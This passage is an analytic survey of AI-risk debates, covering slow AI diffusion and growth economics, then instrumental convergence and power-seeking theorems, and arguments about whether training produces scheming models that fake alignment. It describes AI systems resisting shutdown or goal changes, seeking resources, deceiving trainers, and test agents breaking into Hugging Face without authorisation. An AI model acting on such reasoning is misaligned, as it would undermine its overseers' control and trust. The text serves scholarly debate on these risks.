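Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI will spread as other powerful technologies have, and that people can keep it under control. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

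*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from discovery to effect into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to take advantage of them. Narayanan gives an example in his slides on the paper. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and early users make simple apps with it. In the last stage, people would have software tailored to each of them.

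The last stage was the slow one for electricity. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their plants until they rebuilt them around production lines. That also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently, and each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason for caution is that complex models fail in ways their makers miss. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was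 using doctors' diagnoses of the sepsis it was supposed to predict.

Adoption figures can also overstate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed since 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their original essay that their argument was "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they repeated that recursive self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI and a better design cannot remove them. They added that if they were wrong, they would probably be entirely wrong.

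By July 2026 the claim had become conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. This is a concession, because the 2025 version of the claim held that it would not matter. He still doubts that self-improvement would be enough to change the world quickly, because a model that designed its own successor would not gain human creativity by doing so, and could not avoid clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

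Narayanan also agrees now that AGI has arrived in one sense of the term. He thinks today's models could already transform the economy if people spent a couple of decades making them reliable, fitting them into existing systems and changing regulations. The Riemann proof therefore does not count against his position, and almost no other news from the laboratories would strengthen or weaken it, not even a year of disappointing models.

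His team has tried to measure reliability separately from ability. One agent with a 70% success rate might do the same 70% of tasks correctly on every attempt, so a firm can give it those tasks. Another might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which makes it much less useful. Both would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. OpenAI's figures for its own research agents show a similar pattern.

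### What happens when 90% of the work becomes instant

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days of the work instantly but can't help with the other ten. The project now takes ten days, which is ten times faster, and improving the AI at the work it already does can't shorten it further. If people need another ten days to check the AI's work, the project takes 20 days, which is only five times faster than without AI.

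In software, the share of the work that AI speeds up is much smaller than 90%. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code is about a third of the work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, installing and taking responsibility for it. Even if coding were instant, a project would be at most 1.5 times as fast. He thinks the other parts may be growing as coding gets easier. If they grew by a quarter, a project would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

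Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. The tasks in an economy are "weak links" if having more of one makes up poorly for having too little of another. Suppose tasks that account for a share *s* of total costs become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes. In the standard model, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, output is then multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

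With σ at 0.5, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make the country about 2% richer. Most of the gain comes from the last tasks to become free. Making half of all tasks free would double output, while making 90% free would multiply it by ten and 99% by a hundred.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which automation produces new ideas, and those ideas make further automation possible. They fitted the model to American data and estimated that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, the private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. If AI continues the historical pattern, the model projects growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075, compared with a long-run American average of about 2%. If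 the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth in the model accelerates until incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060.

These results are preliminary, and one of the inputs is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". A bigger concern is that the computer industry's past may be too slow a comparison. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in the fast scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. An economy doubles in less than six years at 13%, and in less than three at 30%. Even 13% would be far faster than any growth the United States has sustained in peacetime.

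Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast is much lower. As Jones and Tonetti report it, he expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), or less than 1% over a decade. Aghion and Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade. Such estimates multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. For example, if AI saves 15% on tasks that make up 5% of GDP, the gain is 0.75%. Their accuracy therefore depends on the guess about which tasks AI will be able to do, and agents that work by themselves for hours were not on the market in 2024.

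The ten years that both estimates cover aren't over, but an early comparison is possible. The study behind the figures for working hours implied that generative AI had already raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875%. A gain at the top of that range would be most of Acemoglu's ten-year total within two years of ChatGPT's release, while one at the bottom would roughly match the pace he predicted. The range is too wide to settle much, and the study inferred it from how much people used AI, not from how much more they produced.

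### Much more code, slightly more software

Programming is the best place to look for bottlenecks, since programmers adopted AI early and leave a public record of every stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and used Microsoft's internal data to see when many of them started using AI tools. They matched each one with a developer who had been about equally active in the same week a year earlier, when these tools were less widespread. The table gives the combined effect of all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

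| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. In the formula above, if the two started with equal weight, unlimited code would raise output at that stage by only 26%. In the four app marketplaces they studied, the number of new apps had risen since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not. Either the extra apps aren't much good, or people take time to find and adopt new ones, and the data don't show which.

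Developers in the study choose when to start using a tool, so someone who has just begun a big project may adopt AI and write more code because of the project. Matching developers on earlier activity reduces this problem, and a check with tools that don't use AI helps to rule it out. Counting releases also misses any increase in how much each release contains, and the study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where AI tools can be valuable. Still, these errors would have to be very large to turn a 30% rise in releases into anything like a 17-fold one.

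*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found an even weaker link between use and output. A program trained to recognise AI's style estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions (small self-contained pieces of code) in the United States. This level of use raised code contributions by 3.6%. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2.8-fold rise in commits, because the 3.6% is an average effect of overall AI use, while the 2.8-fold rise is among people who took up each new tool.

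The first steps of adoption have been fast, though. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) looked for the traces that coding agents leave in 128,018 GitHub projects. It first estimated that 16 to 23% of projects had adopted agents, and a later version put the share at 22 to 29% in February 2026, about a year after such agents came into use. Personal computers took three years to reach 20% of American adults, but they were expensive, and programmers are unusually keen to try new software. The workforce as a whole is well behind programmers. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and only 6% used agents.

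### Jobs

Narayanan says the evidence contradicts the expectation that firms would need a tenth as many engineers if agents made each one ten times as productive. He says that in every case of layoffs blamed on AI that he and Kapoor examined, the company was under financial pressure and AI was a convenient excuse. He adds that there are more radiologists now than a decade ago, when Hinton predicted that AI would replace them within five years. He attributes the growth to faster and cheaper scans, which lead to more scans.

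The evidence on translators is more mixed. The 2025 essay named them among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but Narayanan said in a 2026 lecture that their employment has been more or less stable. Both could be true, since freelancers can lose work while the number of people with the job title stays the same. Total employment is also a poor measure of how much AI has changed an occupation, because it would be the same if AI had done nothing or if AI had doubled each worker's output and demand had doubled too.

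### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

AI agents could spread faster than electric motors did, because a firm can run them on computers it already owns, while a factory had to install the motors and then rebuild itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a product can be available everywhere at once and still take years to change how people work. Their reply is good for a tool that people have to learn to use, but weaker for an agent that can read a firm's documents, operate its existing software and do some of the reorganising itself. Current agents are too unreliable for much of that, so the strength of the reply depends on how fast reliability improves.

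People also disagree about whether AI must spread through the economy to keep improving. Narayanan and Kapoor think much useful knowledge is unwritten and held within particular organisations, so developers will have to learn it sector by sector, as the makers of self-driving cars did over two decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* questions whether every round of progress must wait until the last one is widely deployed. It reports the suggestion that an AI trained to a very high level at programming might pick up general skills, such as planning, that would help it advance in other fields without much feedback from them.

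The most far-reaching reply is that a bottleneck exists only while machines can't do some tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) takes seriously the possibility that AI, combined with advanced robots for physical work, will eventually do every task a person can. In the formula above, *s* would then reach 1, and the limit on output would disappear. Jones and Tonetti cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2023 review of the arguments for explosive growth as one of the works that explore this case.

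Today an economy can build more machines but can't build more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the last. If robots could do all the work, including building robots, mines and power stations, the economy could copy its entire workforce. If building a second set of everything took two years, the economy would grow by 41% a year without any new ideas, and better designs would shorten the two years. But a shortage of workers would limit growth again if even one essential task could be done only by people, or if a law required a person to do it. Many people would vote for such laws.

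Revenue is the best evidence so far that AI is spreading rapidly, since customers don't usually pay large sums for something they never use. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and Williams thinks AI companies may have built the fastest-growing industry in history. But Anthropic's annualised revenue in May, $47 billion, was only about 0.15% of the size of the US economy. If it tripled every year while the economy stood still, it would take a little over three years to reach 5%. These figures are compatible with AI having small effects on the economy today, but they make it harder to believe that the effects will stay small for decades.

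### How much slow diffusion protects against doom

Slow diffusion reduces some of the danger. Millions of AIs could run weapons systems and large parts of the economy only if people put them there. Narayanan says a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be a disaster for democracy whether or not the AI was aligned, and that people should use law and politics to prevent it. If the handover takes twenty years, they will have many chances to do so.

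But his framework also assumes that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that is much more doubtful. An AI company can use a new model to write its own code and run its own experiments without waiting for hospitals or regulators. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might make people more likely to lose control of it. All of that could happen inside one company before most workplaces had adopted AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, similarly allows that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the labour market up to 2035 but says this is not the question that matters.

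The Hugging Face attack in July shows why the stage of development matters. In Breakthrough Journal, two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of catastrophe point out that every high-profile incident of this kind involved models in training or testing. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products. The writers are right to find this reassuring about the products, but it also means that the agents did real damage to another company before anyone had deployed them.

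In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap and that a reader can accept one without the other. Their main safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment. Their economic argument for slow diffusion therefore gives a reader little reason, on its own, to dismiss doom.

Weak links may make some risks worse. Jones observes that a system in which every part matters is slow to improve but easy to break. An AI that was superhuman only at programming would do little for growth, but a malicious user could direct it at the financial system or a virology laboratory. Suppose a service depends on 100 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that the AI can exploit. The chance that at least one of them has such a flaw is 63%.

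Slow adoption can also put defenders at a disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control as an institution stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. A hospital or power company that needs several years to approve an AI security tool would face attackers who could use a new model the day they got it.

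## Whether an intelligent machine would seek power

Even if the growth sceptics are wrong and AI becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, it would still need a reason to do so. No company wants to build a machine that tries to rule the world, and outcome sceptics doubt that anyone would build one by accident. Believers in doom reply that power helps with almost any purpose, so even a machine built for something harmless would seek power.

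### A machine that wants to prove a theorem

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine whose only goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture. The AI researcher Alexander Turner uses this example in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) to explain the danger of power-seeking. More computers would raise the machine's chance of finding a proof, so it turns the whole planet into computers. It has nothing against people and knows they would object, but any resources it left them would lower its chance of success.

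This story relies on two of Bostrom's ideas. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine would not necessarily get bored with proofs or come to care about people. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists five: staying in operation, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and gaining resources. Each would help the theorem machine, which would probably never find the proof if people switched it off or gave it another goal. It would therefore have reason to resist either change, as would a machine whose goal was to make paperclips.

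Together, these ideas are meant to show that a superintelligence would probably seek power. If orthogonality holds, it probably won't share human values unless someone deliberately gives it those values. If convergence holds, it will seek things that people need, whatever its goal. Bostrom concluded that building a superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

Orthogonality shows only that strange goals are possible. A machine trained for some task seems more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other possible goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow calls this a fair concern but sets it aside to see whether the rest of the argument works.

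### Useful is not the same as worth taking

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an AI achieve its goals, that the AI will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for doom depends on the third claim, which is the strongest. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

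Even if more computers would help the theorem machine, seizing them may not be worth the risk. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finding the proof with its own computers and a 95% chance with everyone else's too. If a failed attempt to seize them would get it shut down, the attempt is worth making only if the chance of failure is below about 5%. Even if the seizure were certain to succeed, the machine would hold back if avoiding the harm to people mattered to it more than a twentieth as much as finding the proof.

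Now suppose the conjecture is so hard that the machine has a 10% chance of proving it with its own computers and a 90% chance with everyone's. It would then accept a nearly 89% chance of failing to seize them. To stop it, its dislike of harming people would have to be at least four fifths as strong as its wish for the proof. The argument is therefore much stronger for a machine whose goal is far beyond its means. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the related problem that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it takes to "promote" a goal.

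Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with nation-states. A state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least modestly about their people. They are sympathetic to this objection and regard the force of convergence arguments as still under investigation. The comparison is less reassuring because states have sometimes destroyed weaker peoples whose land they wanted.

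### Pinker and LeCun on the wish to dominate

Pinker thinks believers in doom attribute a human vice to machines. In a passage quoted in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, he mocks the idea that an intelligent tool will develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". In his September 2026 open letter to Alexander, he wrote that stories such as the paperclip machine confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that people want to dominate because their ancestors had to compete to survive and reproduce. AI has no such ancestors, so they saw no reason for it to have the same drive.

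This doesn't answer Bostrom, who never mentions such a drive in his argument. The theorem machine would seek computers as a means of proving theorems. Commenters on the Aaronson debate complain that Pinker has argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence.

Training might also instill some of the drives that evolution did. In one scenario Turner describes, AI agents train on a wide range of tasks, and those that stay running, gain resources and form alliances do better at them. Training rewards these habits until the agents value survival and resources for their own sake. Turner calls the scenario implausibly specific, but it shows that ambition could arise without a history of competition.

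LeCun had a better argument in a 2019 Facebook exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell had pointed out that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. LeCun replied that the reason is gone once the coffee has arrived. Gallow gives a similar example of a machine that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Seizing resources or improving its own mind would delay the milk.

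Modest tasks with a clear end seem fairly safe. A machine that maximised the probability of having delivered the milk might keep checking the fridge and guarding it against thieves, but one that stopped when the job was good enough would not. But companies also want AI to run research programmes and businesses, which have no obvious end.

IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* reports that Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. That brings him closer to his opponents than the line about alpha males suggests, because an agent can do great damage without wanting to dominate.

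### Gallow's machine with random desires

Bostrom's argument is supposed to work even if nobody knows what a superintelligence wants. Gallow tests this by imagining an ideally rational machine, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. He represents her desires by scoring every way the world could turn out, with higher scores for outcomes she would like more.

The draw gives every world the same expected score, and a world is as likely to score a given amount above that average as below it. How much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes the others. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected score.

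Gallow proves that in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, even if one is exterminating humanity and the other is gardening. But with three or more acts, or a series of decisions, some choices become more likely than others. Gallow concedes three such biases.

- *Sia prefers acts that leave less to chance.* The expected score of an act with many possible results is an average of many random numbers, so it usually lands near the middle. An act with one certain result can score very high or very low, and so has a better chance of coming top. This result needs the extra assumption that the scores follow a bell curve.
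- *She tends to keep her desires.* Suppose that Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, and that changing her desires would make her choose *a*. She could keep her desires and get *a*, keep them and get *b*, or change them and get *a*. If each of these outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.
- *She prefers acts that give her more choices later.* Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she takes the first prize only one time in ten.

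Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Sia's preference for later choices is not a preference for staying alive. She would be more likely to choose a round of Russian roulette than a safe option if surviving the round brought another choice and the safe option ended the game. Killing everyone might also leave her with fewer decisions to make, because other agents keep giving her new ones.

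An agent can be biased toward an act and still be very unlikely to do it. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Gallow concludes that the biases he found at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

His result depends heavily on what he lets Sia care about. She scores whole worlds, including her own actions in them, so she might dislike pausing her calculation of the digits of pi to seize more computers. If her desires are random, they give her as many reasons against an act as for it. But a machine that cared only about the final proof would have no such dislikes, so extra computers would be worth taking whenever that was easy and safe enough.

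Answering critics online, Gallow said that his assumptions about rationality were standard and that the better target for objections was how he assigned probabilities to possible desires. But he asked what the critics would use instead. His question is a fair challenge to Bostrom, who wanted a conclusion that didn't depend on what the machine wants. Gallow's argument is much less reassuring about machines that companies train to get results, because their desires won't be drawn at random.

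*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the claim that a rational agent would try to keep its goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because once it has dropped the goal, it no longer has it. This may be right about what rationality requires, but a machine that judges plans by how well their results serve its present goal will still usually rate a change of goal as a loss, which is enough for the doom argument.

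### What Turner's theorem proves

Turner and four co-authors looked for a mathematical proof of instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between a fixed number of states, each of which pays a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and the optimal policy is the one that earns the most reward over time. Here is a small case, simpler than the one in the paper:

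```
start
 ├── shut down ──── off (for good)
 └── enter room
      ├── stay at A
      ├── stay at B
      └── stay at C
```

Suppose the four final places (off, A, B and C) give four different rewards. A patient agent will head for the highest. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and "off" gets the highest in six. In the other 18, the optimal policy is to enter the room. If the room had 99 places instead of three, shutting down would be optimal in one case in 100.

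The theorem generalises this count. Suppose the futures open to the agent after one move include a copy of all those open after another. Then, under some conditions on how the states connect, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first move as favour the second. In this sense, the optimal policy for most reward functions keeps options open and avoids shutdown. Turner and his co-authors define a state's power as roughly how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have.

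The tree contains no people, and the paper offers only a conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. Turner went further in his 2022 dissertation and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He thought there was about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless AI research changed course.

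### Why trained systems may be different

Thorstad has three objections to using the theorem this way. First, an agent that avoids shutdown isn't necessarily trying to disempower anyone. Power in the theorem means the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales or help humanity would seek it too.

Second, he proposes replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, and where it might only count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem favours going there over entering the room. Either engineers can make AI safe by teaching it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same and ignore how many there are. But if the number of states doesn't matter in Dreamland, it's hard to see why it should matter that shutdown is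 only one state.

A defender of the theorem could say that real places differ in ways that matter to many goals, while the states of Dreamland differ only in the number of sheep. That's plausible, but it relies on a view about which goals an AI is likely to have, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

Third, counting rearranged rewards doesn't show what a particular agent wants. Thorstad imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he was never close to having those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Training, like upbringing, doesn't assign values at random. Elstner makes a similar point on a forum, describing the theorems as showing what happens when someone selects from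 an ensemble of agents, which is weaker than showing that one trained agent will probably seek power.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They considered all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed it had learned one of them at random. Under further simplifying assumptions, they showed that the agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is the best reply to Thorstad's third objection, because training can't cover every situation. But the result still depends on treating these goals as equally likely, and training might strongly favour the harmless ones.

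Turner came to doubt that his first theorem reveals much about real systems. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, posted two months after his dissertation, he argued that reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it and need not become the system's goal. He later criticised the 2021 paper for studying optimal policies, which trained systems don't have. This criticism doesn't apply to every version of the theorem, because his dissertation had already extended it to many procedures that fall short of optimal. The extended version still needs an argument connecting the goals a system could be given to the goals training does give it.

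### Weak goals and written goals

All these arguments assume the machine has a goal in a fairly strong sense. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). A system can do useful work and look purposeful without ranking every possible future and pushing towards the best. It might have a loose collection of habits, some of which conflict, and drop one task when given another. Grace thinks economic pressure may produce this weaker kind of system, and it's unclear how strongly a system must pursue a goal to be dangerous.

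The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the power-seeking argument, which Thorstad examines, requires only machines that make and carry out plans and understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans, not perfect maximisers. Carlsmith argues that companies will have strong incentives to build such machines because planning is useful. Companies now sell agents that work alone for hours, which supports his view. But an agent can plan a software project well and still stop when its user tells it to, so the usefulness of planning is weaker evidence that machines will have goals that override everything else.

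Goldstein, one of the philosophers behind the survival stories, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini are more hopeful about such agents. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), they considered agents made by putting a language model inside software that records the agent's goals, plans and memories in ordinary language. They argued that engineers don't have to turn "find a cure for cancer" into a formula that leaves out everything else people care about, because the model can already interpret the request, to some extent, as a decent person would mean it. People can also read the agent's plans.

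Russell imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this strategy to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, and it refused on moral grounds. A simple program that maximised the number of cures could not have done that. The refusal is good evidence that language models understand the instruction, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable agent would do, because, as Turner points out, an AI may know exactly what people want and still not do it.

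The argument from written goals has also become weaker since 2023, because companies now train their agents heavily by trial and error. If that training gives the model habits or aims of its own, the goal in the text file may no longer guide it. A clear description also doesn't make a goal harmless, since a user can type a malicious one just as easily. Still, an agent that starts with a broad understanding of human instructions is very different from Minsky's theorem machine, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that older examples of AI going wrong mostly involved much simpler systems.

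### Necessity, tendency or possibility

Intelligence doesn't necessarily lead to power-seeking. A machine that wants only to fetch milk, or to switch itself off, can be extremely intelligent and still have no use for great power. No one has shown that most goals would lead to catastrophic power-seeking, either. Gallow finds that random desires produce only mild biases, and Turner's theorem depends on counting states that may not matter to any real agent.

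A narrower claim survives these objections. A machine that plans well will tend to seek power if it cares about a result that its own resources can't secure, gives little weight to the people in its way and thinks it would probably succeed. Pinker and LeCun have no good argument against this version, since it doesn't require a wish to dominate. How often it applies depends on what the machine learns in training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July sought access that nobody had given them, so trained systems can take at least the first step toward power. But breaking into a server during a test is very different from wanting to disempower humanity.

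## Whether training gives AI systems the goals their makers intend

Companies train their models to be helpful and honest, but they can reward only what a model does. A model with the intended goals will behave well in training, but so will a model with a different goal if it understands that it must behave well to be released. Some believers in doom think training is likely to produce models that deceive in this way. Many outcome sceptics think this fear is based on a mistake about probability, and that alignment is turning out to be an ordinary engineering problem.

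### What a deceptive model would need

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) is the fullest analysis of the danger. A schemer, in his sense, does well in training as part of a plan to get power later, for itself or for other AIs. It must know that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. It must also care about something beyond the *episode*, the stretch of time over which training rewards results, and conclude that scoring well now is the best way to get what it cares about later.

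A model that lies because training rewarded lying is misaligned but isn't a schemer. Carlsmith thinks schemers are the most frightening misaligned models because they would work hardest to hide their goals and might sabotage efforts to make later systems safe.

He expects advanced models that work on the open internet to know what they are, but he is less sure about the other conditions. Training penalizes a model whenever it gives up reward now for a later benefit, and developers can set up temptations to find models that do this. But companies want AI that can spend a year making money for a business, and training models on long tasks makes even longer-term goals more likely.

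Playing along in training may also fail to protect a schemer's goal, because training keeps adjusting the model's weights throughout. If the goal is a mix of habits and impulses, those adjustments may change it.

Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use methods like those of 2023 to train goal-directed AI that is capable of scheming. He describes this estimate as "just pulling a number from my gut".

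### The counting argument and its parody

Much of the case for expecting schemers rests on counting the goals that would lead a model to score well in training. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as wanting gold coins or wanting the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, staples or happiness, because it would have a reason to collect coins until it was free to do something else. Far more goals would work for a schemer, so training will probably produce one unless something favours the alternatives.

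On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue more broadly that an AI would aim at something other than what it was trained for because "there are many ways to perform well in training."

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A neural network that has learned the real pattern in its training data must give specific answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised the data can answer them in any way. There are therefore far more ways to memorise the data than to learn the pattern, so by the same reasoning neural networks should almost never learn anything useful.

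Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each. A rule picked at random from all those that fit the 992 sums would get a new sum right about once in 20,000 attempts, but real networks do learn to generalise.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. These networks scored almost perfectly in training and no better than chance on new data, even though their parameters were often close to those of a normal network. Ordinary training avoided all of these bad solutions and reached 98.5% on new data.

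Belrose and Pope conclude that it is a mistake to treat every possible outcome as equally likely. Dice land on each side equally often because people make them that way, but nobody designed training to pick goals evenly. They also doubt that an AI has a separate "goal slot" to fill. They see a goal as a summary of how a system behaves, so the way to predict an AI's goals is to look at the behaviour in its training data.

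Belrose and Pope give further reasons to think training disfavours schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour completely on a subtle sign that it can escape. Scheming also takes long chains of if-then reasoning, which they think would be hard to build into a network. This last argument looks weaker now that reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they act. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, at least 250 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, though his applies only to systems already able to scheme.

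### What survives of the counting argument

One reply is that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Training searches through settings of a network's numbers, and many settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of storage. A memorised table that takes up 900 bits leaves 100 free, so there are 2^100 ways to store it. A rule that takes up 100 bits leaves 900 free, so there are 2^900 ways to store it. Counted this way, the settings that store a simple rule vastly outnumber those that store a memorised table, and the counting argument correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

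The parody therefore doesn't refute every counting argument, but the repaired version depends on which goals are simple. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that an unspecified goal takes less space to describe than helpfulness. He grants that deception takes extra computation, because a deceiver must track both the truth and its story, but he thinks this might matter very little. He also doubts that scheming is a good way to think about today's language models, and says counting provides negligible evidence where scheming isn't a serious possibility.

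Carlsmith had already distanced himself from the simple version. He imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of training can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a very large training run might have a million. He compares the problem with guessing where Bob ate dinner. If the city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, there is some reason to guess Chinese, but the ratio matters much less if Bob prefers Mexican food.

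Carlsmith relies on what he calls the "hazy counting argument". He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. He admits that the argument is unprincipled.

The halving example assumes that training can select against schemers, which is possible only if scheming affects how well the model does or which solutions training favors. A perfect schemer scores as well as an honest model. Carlsmith points out that schemers have to do extra reasoning, which would put them at some disadvantage, but nobody knows whether the disadvantage is large enough to matter.

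*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a middle position, that the share of goals that are safe depends on how you describe the space of goals. It compares this to an old puzzle about a triangle with equal sides whose corners lie on a circle. The chance that a random straight line across the circle is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the line. It is a third if you pick the line's two ends at random, a half if you pick its distance from the center, and a quarter if you pick its midpoint.

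A critic in the discussion below the post replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any description of them. The post's author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution regularly produces legs. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but that the evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how training works.

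The counting argument seems to give a reason to check for schemers, but it can't support high confidence that training will produce them. It can't support a probability as low as 0.1% either, because a model that generalises well could still generalise from the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem, but somebody had to know that the coin's position was what needed to vary.

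### Why alignment might be easy

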